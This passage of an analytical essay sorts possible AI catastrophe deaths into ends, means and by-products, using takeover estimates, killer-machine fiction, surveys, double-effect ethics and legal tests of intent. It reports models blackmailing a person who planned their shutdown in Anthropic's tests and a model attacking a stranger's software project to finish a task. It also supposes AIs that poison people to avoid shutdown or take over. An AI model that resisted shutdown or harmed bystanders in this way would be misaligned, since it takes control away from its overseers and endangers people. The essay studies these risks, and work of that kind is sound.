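He has also changed his own estimates. In a comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and he later cut this to about 20%. After publishing his notes, he raised the chance that expansion kills most people to 35% and the chance that it has an effect like extinction to 25%. With these figures, his original calculation gives roughly a 32% chance of extinction and an expected death toll of 57% of people.

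A researcher at RAND writes in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%. The researcher's team doubted that such predictions were much use for policy, so they asked instead whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. That question is easier to study, but we can't learn from it which motive to worry about.

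Greenblatt's calculation is still useful because it shows which guess someone has to reject to reject his conclusion. But treating the difference between his 25% and someone else's 35% as a finding would be a mistake.

### Would better numbers change anything?

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about these figures should hardly affect what people do. Whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%, the survivors would have lost control of their future, and that future would probably be much worse. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Levin agrees that his dispute with Greenblatt matters little in practice on most views.

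This argument is convincing for people who already want to prevent a takeover, but others may reasonably care about the difference. A commenter on Soares's post argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them they will almost certainly die would, if false, mislead them about what they care about most. The commenter compares this to a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone.

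The division of deaths by cause can also matter even when the total doesn't. Greenblatt points out that some measures might not prevent an eventual takeover but could still save many lives by reducing the deaths from earlier failed attempts. Those measures would not prevent later deaths caused by the oceans boiling.

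## What do stories of hateful machines get right and wrong?

By Greenblatt's figures, AIs that hate people would cause less than an eighth of the deaths from a takeover. Few of fiction's most famous killer machines closely fit the stereotype of a machine that becomes conscious, hates its makers and tries to exterminate them.

### Why fictional machines kill

The best example of a machine that treats harm as an end is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive for 109 years to torture. In a speech reprinted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, it tells them that engraving the word "hate" on every tiny part of its millions of miles of circuits wouldn't express a billionth of what it feels. AM still wants these people to suffer even though it has no rivals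 and nothing left to gain, so the harm is an end in itself.

The Namibian's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* points out that AM is suffering too and blames people for it. So even AM is motivated by revenge, which is much more common in humans than a wish to harm everyone.

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920), in which a company makes artificial people to do all the work. They revolt, and their leaders order them to kill every human, save the factories and mines, and get back to work. One robot, Radius, despises humans for giving orders and doing nothing, and wants to be their master. The robots show some hostility, but the killing looks mostly like a means of ending their servitude and taking over. It also backfires, because the robots don't know how to make more of themselves. By the end of the play, their machines produce only lumps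 of meat, and they are begging the last human to discover the secret of life. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, by contrast, the AIs keep people alive until they can manage without them.

*What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (The Conversation, 2024) describes HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), as having ambiguous motives. In the film, HAL kills most of the crew after learning that two of them plan to disconnect him, and he says he is protecting the mission. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, adds that HAL was ordered to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and that he malfunctioned because he had to deceive people he was designed to inform. HAL shows no dislike of the astronauts, and he harms them as a means to another end.

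In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and fires missiles when the two governments cut the connection between the computers. It then announces that it will abolish war, famine and disease, and that people will come to love it. The deaths are a means of making people obey, but the motive resembles the distorted concern of an AI that locks people in to keep them safe.

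Skynet, the enemy in the *Terminator* films, is probably the machine people most often mean when they talk about evil AI. In *Terminator 2* (1991), it starts a nuclear war because its operators panic and try to switch it off. It fires at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home. This is instrumental harm too, and a fairly good illustration of instrumental convergence.

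### How often is the machine a villain?

A few famous examples may not be typical. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a trained model to classify more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. AI characters were villains about half the time, and that share has stayed steady for seventy years.

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used software to group passages from synopses of 113 films about AI by their vocabulary. The largest group, with 27% of the classified passages, mostly shows AI as humanity's enemy. Another group, with 22%, mostly shows AI helping people in their battles. These are shares of text, so long synopses of a few series count heavily. Much of the first group comes from the *Terminator* films and much of the second from *Star Wars*.

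Neither study sorts the villains by motive. The words that mark the enemy group include "gun", "shoot" and "truck", which suggest chases but don't show why the machine is chasing anyone. In *The Matrix* (1999), which Peiro and colleagues examine more closely, machines enslave humanity and use people's bodies as a source of energy. These machines are villains, but they harm people as a means of getting energy.

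Even if hateful machines were common in films, the films would be poor evidence about real machines, because writers choose villains for their dramatic value. Stat Significant complains that the Entity, the AI in the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, is boring because it has a master plan and little else. An AI that lets everyone die because it needs their farmland would make a boring villain for the same reason.

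### What are people afraid of?

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, sorts the themes of 300 works into four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, the hope of using AI to dominate others is paired with the fear of an uprising, in which people's own weapons turn on them. The pairs are about whether people stay in control, and an uprising could be motivated by hatred or self-defence.

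In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK about these themes, before ChatGPT was released. They described an uprising by saying that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", and did not mention hatred.

| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
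| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| People prefer AI's company to each other's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

People worried at least as much about machines replacing them as about machines gaining power. Of those who explained what AI is, a quarter mentioned robots. Some people gave answers like "scary" or "creepy" instead of an explanation. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two named *The Terminator*. Films may still have had an influence, since people can absorb an image without naming its source, but these answers are hardly evidence that Skynet dominates public opinion.

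Later research has similar findings. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of 100 influential people in AI. The public feared AI getting out of control, while the influential people emphasized regulation more. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of many surveys, found that people mainly worry about jobs, privacy and loss of control.

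These results make it doubtful that the public believes in hateful machines and needs to be persuaded otherwise. People can fear losing control of AI without having a theory of what it would want. But the surveys are inconclusive, because none of these questions offered a choice between a hostile AI and an indifferent one.

### Why safety writers prefer an indifferent machine

Writers on AI safety often ask readers to picture a paperclip maximizer instead of the Terminator. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), Carlsmith says this is partly because people keep confusing sentience, the ability to feel, with the kind of agency that could kill them. An AI could plan well enough to be dangerous without feeling anything, so anyone who waits for signs of consciousness before worrying may wait too long.

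The paperclip maximizer is also a reply to people who say that machines won't attack us because they can't hate. They assume that an AI would kill only out of hatred, which Yudkowsky denies in his sentence about atoms.

This is a good answer, but it concedes more to the objection than it has to. Terminal hostility is a preference, and an AI could have it without feeling hatred. A chess program tries to trap its opponent's king without feeling anything about the king, and an AI whose goal was human suffering could plan for it in the same way. In the formula, w would be negative whether or not the AI was conscious, so proving that machines can't feel would not rule out a hostile one.

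Carlsmith points out that an AI that killed us could be conscious, as human murderers and enemy soldiers are. He thinks the paperclip maximizer thought experiment subtly encourages people to imagine being killed by a factory instead. We might still have to defend ourselves against a conscious AI, but we would have reason to care what happened to it.

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet fears being switched off, which is just what many safety writers warn about. The films are more misleading about what a dangerous AI would look like. Instead of whirling knives or metal claws, Carlsmith expects AIs that are funny, gracious and very good at understanding people, at least when they need to be.

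Someone who has learned to look for a cold machine might trust a charming one too easily. Neither the Terminator nor the paperclip maximizer illustrates this danger as well as *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot gets a man to fall in love with her, then leaves him locked behind glass to die. The scene is chilling because she doesn't even look at him.

### Does indifference assume a single machine?

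The paperclip maximizer is one AI with one goal, which it pursues everywhere and without limit. In reality, there might be many AIs that disagree with each other and have muddled goals that change with the situation. The economist Robin Hanson objects to treating AIs as a united side against humanity. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they banded together, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a team. AIs might likewise form alliances with people against other AIs.

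This is a strong objection to stories in which all the world's AIs turn on humanity at once. It also weakens the argument that an indifferent AI would convert everything within reach into something else, because rivals could stop it and an AI with muddled goals might not try.

The objection that AIs will disagree does much less to show that indifference is safe. Several indifferent AIs could ruin the climate while competing with each other, even if none of them was trying to take over. An AI also doesn't need one consistent goal to neglect people. If it gives no weight to a town downstream on the day it drains its coolant, the town is in danger even if the AI is kind on other days. The objection is most reassuring if laws and rivals would still protect people after AIs had most of the power, but that is much less certain than the claim that AIs will disagree.

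### Is indifference just mistrust?

Carlsmith criticizes the source of the belief in indifference. He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who loved wild bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska before one killed and ate him in 2003. In *Grizzly Man*, his documentary about Treadwell, Werner Herzog says he sees no kinship or mercy in the bears' faces, only "the overwhelming indifference of nature".

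Carlsmith finds a similar attitude in Yudkowsky's writing and calls it "deep atheism", a basic mistrust of both nature and intelligence. He reconstructs the reasoning roughly like this:

1. Nobody good designed the universe, so we can't assume that things are as they ought to be.
2. Wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it.
3. There are many more ways for things to be indifferent to what we value than to be good, so indifference is the natural first guess.
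4. Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't give it good ones, so the same guess applies to a very intelligent AI.

Carlsmith accepts much of this but warns against relying too heavily on the third step, because evidence can easily overturn a first guess. Most people aren't called Joe, for example, but it takes very little evidence to establish that he is. The first guess also depends on what we value. Someone who thinks only avoiding suffering matters should expect most arrangements of matter to be fine, because most of them don't suffer.

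As a warning about first guesses, this succeeds, especially for language models, whose behaviour and training we can study.

Carlsmith's point doesn't show that AIs will care about us, and he doesn't claim that it does. A mistrustful person can still be right, as anyone who warned Treadwell about the bears would have been. Carlsmith thinks concrete predictions matter more than philosophical moods, and he worries that his essays will tempt people to argue about the moods instead.

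The mistrust could still do harm if people acted on it without checking it. Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating AIs as alien outsiders and wanting too much control over the values of future minds. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible but shares some of the discomfort. He argues that if a small difference in values is enough to make an AI untrustworthy, the same reasoning soon applies to other humans. People already have ways of living with others whose values they don't share, such as dividing power, and he thinks these could help with AIs too. That seems right for AIs that are roughly our equals, but these methods are harder to use if one of the AIs can take what it wants.

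### Machines that have read the stories

The indifference picture is hardest to apply to language models. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has a single goal unrelated to human culture, whereas a language model learns to imitate many characters, including AM and Skynet. It may act as though w were positive in one conversation and negative in the next. If Anthropic is right that science fiction contributed to the blackmail in its tests, stories about dangerous machines have helped cause the kind of behavior they describe.

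A model would learn different things from these stories depending on why their machines kill. HAL and Skynet attack people who want to switch them off, and the models that blackmailed Kyle also acted against someone who planned to shut them down. A model that copied AM would torment people even if it gained nothing, which the ordinary models in those tests didn't do. The resemblance to HAL and Skynet doesn't prove that the models were copying fiction, since self-protection is useful for most goals. But it suggests that a model trained on a lot of science fiction would be more likely to defend itself ruthlessly than to harm people out of hatred.

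Of the three criticisms, this one is the strongest against the idea that today's models cause harm out of indifference. A developer who considered only indifference would have no reason to check whether a model had learned to play a vengeful character. But indifference still describes some of these models' worst behaviour, such as when Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project to finish a task.

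## Is the line between means and by-product sound in moral philosophy?

Moral philosophers have long distinguished harm as a means from harm as a by-product to decide when a person may do something that will kill someone. They disagree about exactly where to draw the line and how much it matters.

### Aquinas and the two bombers

Augustine had argued that nobody may kill in private self-defence. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Someone who strikes an attacker may intend only to stay alive, even if the blow kills. Aquinas added that using more force than the defence needs is still wrong.

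Later Catholic writers developed this into the principle of double effect, which holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect though not as a means to the same good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* includes a version from 1949 by Joseph Mangan, with four conditions:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
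3. The bad effect is not what produces the good one.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough to justify it.

Michael Walzer, who wrote about the ethics of war, argued that the agent must also try to keep the harm small, even if this means accepting more risk or giving up some of the benefit.

The standard example compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the blast will kill civilians nearby. Even if both kill the same number of people, many think that only the tactical bomber's mission could be permissible. Double effect explains this judgment because the terror bomber uses the deaths as a means, which violates the second and third conditions.

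### Where the three kinds of harm fall

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, explains that people intend both their ends and their means in the strict sense. Following Jeremy Bentham, she says that they only "obliquely" intend the other consequences they foresee, an idea also used in criminal law. Terminal and instrumental harm are therefore both strictly intended, and foreseen incidental harm is not. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that hardly anyone defends harm as an end, except perhaps when the victims deserve it. The doctrine of double effect is therefore mostly useful for separating means from side effects.

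Foot gives an example that works much like the removal test. The driver of a runaway tram steers away from five men and toward one. If the one man finds a foothold and survives, the driver doesn't climb down and kill him with a crowbar. But a judge who frames an innocent man to satisfy rioters, who will otherwise kill five hostages, needs the man dead. If the hanging fails, the judge must find another way to kill him.

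The two AIs at the river would differ in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of the town's 10,000 residents drink only bottled water. The AI dumping coolant would kill the other 9,000 and leave these people alone, but the AI trying to prevent a shutdown would have a reason to kill them too.

Foot doesn't accept this as a defence of double effect. It shows that intended deaths are more certain, but the doctrine is sound only if aiming at a death matters morally in itself. But for predicting what an AI will do, the difference in certainty is what matters.

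Double effect and the removal test can classify a side effect differently when the agent welcomes it. Delaney (2015) observes in *The Doctrine of Double Effect* that a tactical bomber may be glad about the civilian deaths and a terror bomber may regret them. An AI with a negative w might likewise drain its coolant into the river because the river is close, and be pleased with the resulting deaths. The deaths would be a side effect on Delaney's account, but terminal harm under the removal test, because the AI would count its plan as worse if everyone survived. The removal test seems more useful here, since this AI might look for other ways to kill people after draining its coolant.

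### Did the bomber need them dead?

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until their government surrenders. The plan would work just as well if they hid in deep shelters and came out after the war. The bomber could therefore say that he intended only the appearance of death, and that the actual deaths were a side effect.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Foot illustrates it with a fat man who gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as floodwater rises. The explorers have a stick of dynamite, and Foot imagines them arguing that they don't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She thinks defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse, but would have trouble saying how close a harm must be to what someone is aiming at before it counts as part of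 the aim.

The same excuse applies to an AI that uses people's bodies as material. At the end of Critch and Tsimerman's story, AIs harvest humans because they need the carbon in their bodies. If people could somehow give up their bodies and go on living, the AIs would get just as much carbon. Removing only the deaths would therefore make the AIs' plan no less effective, so on a strict reading of the removal test the deaths are a by-product.

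That answer is incomplete, because taking someone's body apart already harms them, and the AIs do it to get carbon. The harm is a means if we describe it as dismantling people and a by-product if we describe it as their deaths.

This problem extends beyond strange cases. The AI that poisons a town to avoid a shutdown only needs to keep the residents away from the switch, and a very long sleep would achieve that as well as death. McMahan notes that hardly any plan strictly requires somebody to die or suffer. If an agent intends only what it strictly needs, very little harm will count as instrumental.

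One solution is that an agent also intends whatever is very close to its means. McMahan objects that this would condemn acts that some supporters of double effect want to allow. Suppose someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is a flamethrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say that the defender may intend to stop the attacker without intending to kill him. But stopping him this way seems as close to killing him as making civilians look dead is to killing them.

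Mark Johnston and David Lewis separately devised a case in which enemy leaders surrender as soon as they detect a huge explosion over one of their cities. The deaths play no part in persuading them, yet the mission looks like terror bombing. Delaney once tried to handle this case by treating the bombing and the deaths as parts of a single complex intention. He later saw that his solution also applied to the tactical bomber, who has chosen the bombing and the deaths together too. He now considers the problem "technically intractable" and thinks that people have to use their judgment.

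### Using people and removing them

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, asks whether the agent intended to involve the victims, rather than whether it intended to harm them. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves its purpose, and they come to harm at least partly as a result. In indirect agency, either the agent intends no such involvement or the involvement isn't what harms them. Quinn holds that direct agency is harder to justify, because the agent presumes that other people are available for its purposes.

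The terror bomber may not strictly need the civilians to die, but he certainly intends his bombs to hit them, so he harms them by direct agency. AIs that harvest human bodies for materials also harm people by direct agency. They may not need people to die, but they intentionally put them through their factories, which kills them.

Quinn also divides direct agency into two kinds, usually called opportunistic and eliminative. McMahan (2018) reports in *Nonresponsible Killers* that the first "benefits from the presence of the victim", while the second aims to remove an obstacle that the victim presents. Both harm people as a means, but only opportunistic agency needs the victims to be there. Quinn suggests that this makes opportunistic agency harder to justify.

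Philosopher Jonathan Quong's *The Morality of Defensive Force* offers a related test, which *The Scope of the Means Principle* discusses. Quong asks whether the act could succeed if the victims and their rightful property were absent. For an AI that gives human welfare no weight, we can also ask whether it would have been better or worse off if the people had never been there.

| What the AI does | If the people had never been there | Kind of agency |
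|---|---|---|
| Harvests people's bodies as material | Worse off, with less material | Direct, opportunistic |
| Studies simulated people who suffer | Worse off, with nobody to study | Direct, opportunistic |
| Poisons people to prevent a shutdown | Better off, with nobody to shut it down | Direct, eliminative |
| Drains coolant into the river | No difference | Indirect |

Quinn's account sorts the cases more cleanly than the removal test does. With the simulations, the result of the removal test depends on whether the AI needs its subjects to suffer. On Quinn's account this doesn't matter, because the AI is using them either way.

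The division also helps predict what an AI would do if everyone tried to leave Earth. An AI that wanted people out of the way would let them go, unless it expected them to come back or build a rival elsewhere. An AI that wanted their bodies for material would have a reason to stop them, though perhaps a weak one if asteroids were a better source.

Hostile AIs differ in a similar way. An AI that only wants no people to exist would be satisfied with an empty planet, but one that wants people to suffer, like AM in Harlan Ellison's story, needs victims and might create some if it had none.

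Quong's test gives an odd result when an AI takes people's land. Suppose an AI covers farms with solar panels and the farmers starve. Under Quong's test, the AI uses the farmers as a means because it needs their land, even though it doesn't need them. If it had legally bought the land beforehand, the same starvation would count as a side effect. Property rights may well matter to whether the AI wrongs the farmers. But we can learn little about its motives from them, so for classifying AI catastrophes it seems better to ask only whether the AI needs the people themselves.

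### Is Quinn's line in the right place?

McMahan calls Quinn's proposal the most promising version of double effect but thinks it covers too much. Suppose someone asks a wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and close the car windows, and a one-in-a-million bolt of lightning kills him. Asking him seems to count as harmful direct agency, because his involvement served a purpose and led to his death. So does summoning someone for jury duty, which restricts their freedom.

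Quinn replies that the doctrine of double effect applies only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. McMahan answers that the doctrine then covers too little. Suppose an heir asks his uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him. Asking someone to close car windows violates no right, so Quinn can't say that this request is worse than the same request made without that hope.

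McMahan's solution is to look at what the agent intends and believes. On his version, an act is potentially harmful direct agency if the agent means to involve someone in its plans and one of the following is true:

- The effect the agent intends for that person is itself bad for them.
- The agent knows that the effect is bad for them under another description.
- The agent believes that the effect will be enough, in the circumstances, to cause them serious harm or make it very likely.

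The innocent request no longer counts because the risk is tiny, but the hopeful heir's request does because he intends to expose his uncle to danger. McMahan deals with jury duty separately by allowing that a person's consent, duty or guilt can cancel the usual objection to harming them as a means.

This also deals with AIs that use people as material, since they know that nobody survives the process. But it depends heavily on what an AI believes. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the programmer it attacked was simulated, McMahan's version would treat it much like an agent that had made an honest mistake. A version for AIs would need a way to handle beliefs that an AI has talked itself into.

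In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) doubt that direct agency is always harder to justify. In one of their examples, a bomb in a library threatens some valuable books. Someone who knows about the bomb asks Mary, who doesn't, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another version, the person carries the bomb to the table where Mary is working, leaves it there and runs. Quinn's account makes the second version easier to justify because only the first uses Mary. Fischer and colleagues think the two are equally bad. They add that the second seems so objectionable partly because Mary's death serves no purpose.

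Mary at her table is in much the same position as the town beside the river. Quinn's distinction still describes a real difference in how the two plans work, but this example makes it hard to believe that the agent who uses nobody is always less to blame.

### The chairman who doesn't care

Most people don't use the word "intentional" as the bomber example requires. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman. In one, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as possible. In the other, the programme will help the environment instead, and he doesn't care about that either.

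When the programme did harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. When it helped, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar pattern when 42 people read about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When the same order moved them out of danger, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 out of 6, while praise for the help averaged 1.4.

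The chairman is like an AI with w = 0, at least in his attitude toward the environment. Most people would presumably say that an indifferent AI had poisoned the town intentionally, even if it was only getting rid of coolant.

The doctrine of double effect is supposed to explain why some acts are wrong by pointing to what the agent intended. If people call a harm intended partly because they already disapprove of it, the explanation is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. Readers who say that this person intended the worker's death, but that someone who did the same to save five people didn't, may be judging intention by whether they approve of the act.

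The Knobe effect is less of a problem for sorting AI harms, because the removal test and the question about absent people concern how well an AI's plan would work if something were different, and don't depend on the word "intentional". But the effect is a reason to be careful with surveys, and perhaps with language models that have learned from human writing, because answers about whether an AI meant to cause a disaster may instead reflect how bad the disaster was.

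### Unintended but not excused

The doctrine of double effect permits harm as a by-product only when the agent pursues a good end, the harm is proportionate to that end, and the agent makes some effort to keep the harm small. We can classify an AI's harm as a by-product without any of these conditions being met, so the classification does not excuse the harm.

Foot describes a real case in which merchants sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. She compares them with imaginary gravediggers who hand out the same oil so that they will have more graves to dig. The gravediggers use the deaths as a means, while for the merchants the deaths are a side effect of making money. Foot says that both are murderers in morality and in law, and that a believer in double effect needn't think the merchants any less wicked.

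An AI that knowingly drains coolant into the town's river is like the merchants. Its reasoning also differs from the doctrine's fourth condition in a way the formula makes clear. The AI goes ahead whenever g is larger than wh, and w is just the weight that it happens to give human lives. Double effect requires at least

g > w\*h

where w\* is the weight that human lives ought to have and g is a real good, not just whatever the AI wants. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each power plant saves 100 lives by keeping hospitals running. If lives are all that matters here, one life is worth at least a hundredth of a plant. The deaths of 10,000 people then outweigh 100 plants, and the AI poisoned the river to save one.

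A harm can be proportionate to its end and still violate the requirement to minimize harm. International humanitarian law requires armies to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and to warn them before an attack if circumstances permit. An AI with w = 0 wouldn't give up anything to warn the town.

Bennett thought that killing people as a side effect was in one way worse than killing them as a means. In a passage quoted in an E-International Relations article, he says that someone who kills this way treats people "as nothing", because they play no part in the plan. According to the article itself, the two kinds of killing are equally wrong. Bennett's remark fits an indifferent AI much better than a tactical bomber who takes extra risks to spare civilians.

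Foot came to think double effect was the wrong explanation for cases like the tram and the judge. She put more weight on the difference between injuring people and failing to help them. On her view, the driver must injure either one man or five, while the judge would injure one man to help others. The AI at the river injures the town whether it pours in poison or coolant, so Foot's distinction doesn't excuse it either.

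Harm as a means isn't always wrong. Surgeons amputate limbs to save their patients' lives, and Quinn allows that a large enough benefit can justify direct agency. Double effect is most useful for judging an AI that means well. Suppose an AI that controls a river's dams can save a town only by flooding a farm, which may kill the farmer. The doctrine could allow this if the AI had no less harmful option and did all it could to warn the farmer. It would not allow the AI to drown the farmer to scare the townspeople into leaving, even if that saved just as many lives.

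Some philosophers reject even this use of the doctrine. Delaney discusses an objection by Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argues that the terror bomber's intention shows that he is a bad man, but doesn't make his mission worse than another with the same results. Delaney replies that an intention can be part of what an act is, as it is in murder. If Thomson is right, double effect is a poor guide to which acts are permissible, but the distinction between means and by-product would still help predict what an AI will do next.

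## How could a court or a test tell which kind of harm an AI intended?

Predicting what an AI will do next from the harm it has caused requires knowing why it caused that harm. The AI may not say, or may lie. Criminal courts have the same difficulty with people, and judges have developed rules for deciding what a defendant intended. Computer scientists have also tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it in a machine.

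### Four grades of guilt

A serious crime usually has a mental element, which lawyers call mens rea, as well as a physical one. A killing can be murder, manslaughter or no crime at all, depending on what the killer knew and wanted. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many US states have adapted, distinguishes four mental states:

- A person acts purposely if causing the result is their "conscious object".
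- They act knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
- They act negligently if they don't notice such a risk but should have.

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Advisory Group Memo No 8 Changes for Second Draft Report No 2* (2017) illustrates the mental state of knowledge with the example of a children's rights campaigner who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. The campaigner would prefer not to hurt the night guard, but is practically certain that the explosion will kill him.

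Purpose covers means as well as ends. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though this was only a means to his end.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who coined the term oblique intent, imagined a hunter who shoots at a stag while realising the arrow is just as likely to hit King William II. Bentham said the hunter would kill the king intentionally, but obliquely. The term now has a narrower meaning, covering results that someone doesn't aim at but knows are virtually certain to follow, so Bentham's hunter would probably count as reckless today.

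### How certain is certain enough?

The English rule comes mainly from three murder cases. In *R v Moloney* (1985), a drunken soldier accepted his stepfather's challenge to see who could load a shotgun faster. The soldier won, his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and the soldier shot him dead. He said that he hadn't aimed and that it was "just a lark". The trial judge told the jury that people intend whatever they foresee will probably happen. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected this and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter.

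One of the judges, Lord Bridge, gave the example of a man who boards a plane to escape pursuit, knowing that it is going to Manchester. The man intends to travel to Manchester even if it is the last place he wants to be. But under the removal test, his arrival there is a by-product, since he would be just as happy if the plane landed somewhere else.

In *R v Nedrick* (1986), a man with a grudge against a woman poured paraffin through her letter box and set it alight, and the fire killed her 12-year-old son. He told the police that he had only wanted to wake her up and frighten her. The Court of Appeal held that jurors in such cases may infer an intention to kill or seriously injure only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised this.

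In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told the jury that awareness of a "substantial risk" of serious injury was enough to show intention. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter, and it kept the test of virtual certainty. All three defendants were convicted of manslaughter in the end.

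The judges were less clear about whether foreseeing that a death is certain counts as intending it or is only strong evidence of intention. In *Moloney*, Lord Hailsham said that foresight and intention are different things. In *Woollin*, Lord Steyn said that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. The difference rarely matters to a jury, but it matters for AI because, if foresight is only evidence, someone could rebut it by showing that the AI wasn't aiming at the deaths.

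### Ends and means together, by-products apart

The legal grades fit the kinds of AI harm roughly as follows, if we imagine a person in the AI's place with the same beliefs:

| What the AI does | Kind of harm | Legal grade |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons the river because it wants people dead | Terminal | Purpose |
| Poisons the river to prevent a shutdown | Instrumental | Purpose |
| Drains coolant, virtually certain that people will die | Incidental | Knowledge, or oblique intent |
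| Drains coolant, aware of an unjustifiable one-in-ten risk that people will die | Incidental | Recklessness |
| Drains coolant, unaware of a risk it should have noticed | Incidental | Negligence |
| Drains coolant when nobody could have foreseen the danger | Incidental | None |

The law puts harm as an end and harm as a means in one grade, and divides by-products according to how certain they were. This is close to the opposite of what would help predict an AI's behaviour. An AI with w = 0 would drain its coolant into the river whether the chance of killing people was 10% or 99.99%. A court would call it reckless in the first case and say it obliquely intended the deaths in the second, although its attitude to people was the same in both.

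Suppose a superintelligent AI expands its industry, knowing that the waste heat will kill everyone. It has nothing against people and gains nothing from their deaths. But it foresees those deaths as virtually certain, so it meets the test for oblique intent, and a human who did the same could be guilty of murder. The better an AI is at prediction, the more of its by-product harms will meet this test, because it will more often foresee a harm as virtually certain rather than as just a risk.

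Scale can have the same effect. Suppose an AI drains coolant into 1,000 rivers, each with an independent 1% chance of killing someone. For any one river, it is at most reckless. But the chance that it kills nobody at all is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

so it can be virtually certain that people will die without knowing who or where. The English cases concern people who did one dangerous thing in one place, and they don't settle how to judge this.

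Requiring virtual certainty also causes a problem when a plan might fail. If an AI has a 60% chance of taking over, and its factories would then certainly make the Earth too hot to live on, the deaths are only 60% likely, which is far from virtual certainty. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, proposed a definition that deals with this well by counting a result as intended when the person knows that it would follow in the ordinary course of events if their plan succeeded. Without such a rule, a bomber who blew up a plane for the insurance money could escape a murder charge by using an unreliable bomb.

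### Definitions for an algorithm

Jurors can draw on their own experience of being human when they judge a defendant, but this may mislead them about a machine. Hal Ashton has adapted the legal categories into definitions of intent for algorithms, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, took the requirements for their own definition largely from him. Ashton's definitions cover four kinds of intent:

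- An algorithm directly intends a result if it had other options, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and was aiming at it. The result need not be likely, since an assassin who tries a very long shot still intends to hit.
- It has means-end intent toward a result that is a necessary step to something it directly intends. Ashton treats this as just as blameworthy as direct intent.
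- It obliquely intends a side effect if it considers the effect almost certain to follow from its action, or from the success of its plan. This doesn't apply to the very outcome it is trying to prevent, as when a surgeon operates on a patient who will probably die anyway.
- It has ulterior intent if it is committed to doing something later, should some condition arise, and would then intend the result.

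The concept of ulterior intent is especially useful for AI safety. Suppose an AI will poison the river only if the residents start organising to shut it down. It has this intent today, even though the residents are still content. A human with the same plan might change their mind before acting, but if the AI no longer learns, its later behaviour is already fixed, and researchers might discover the intent by simulating a residents' meeting about shutting it down.

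The problem of closeness arises again with means-end intent. Killing the residents isn't strictly necessary to prevent a shutdown, so under this definition the AI that poisons them may not have intended their deaths.

### What if the deaths would have happened anyway?

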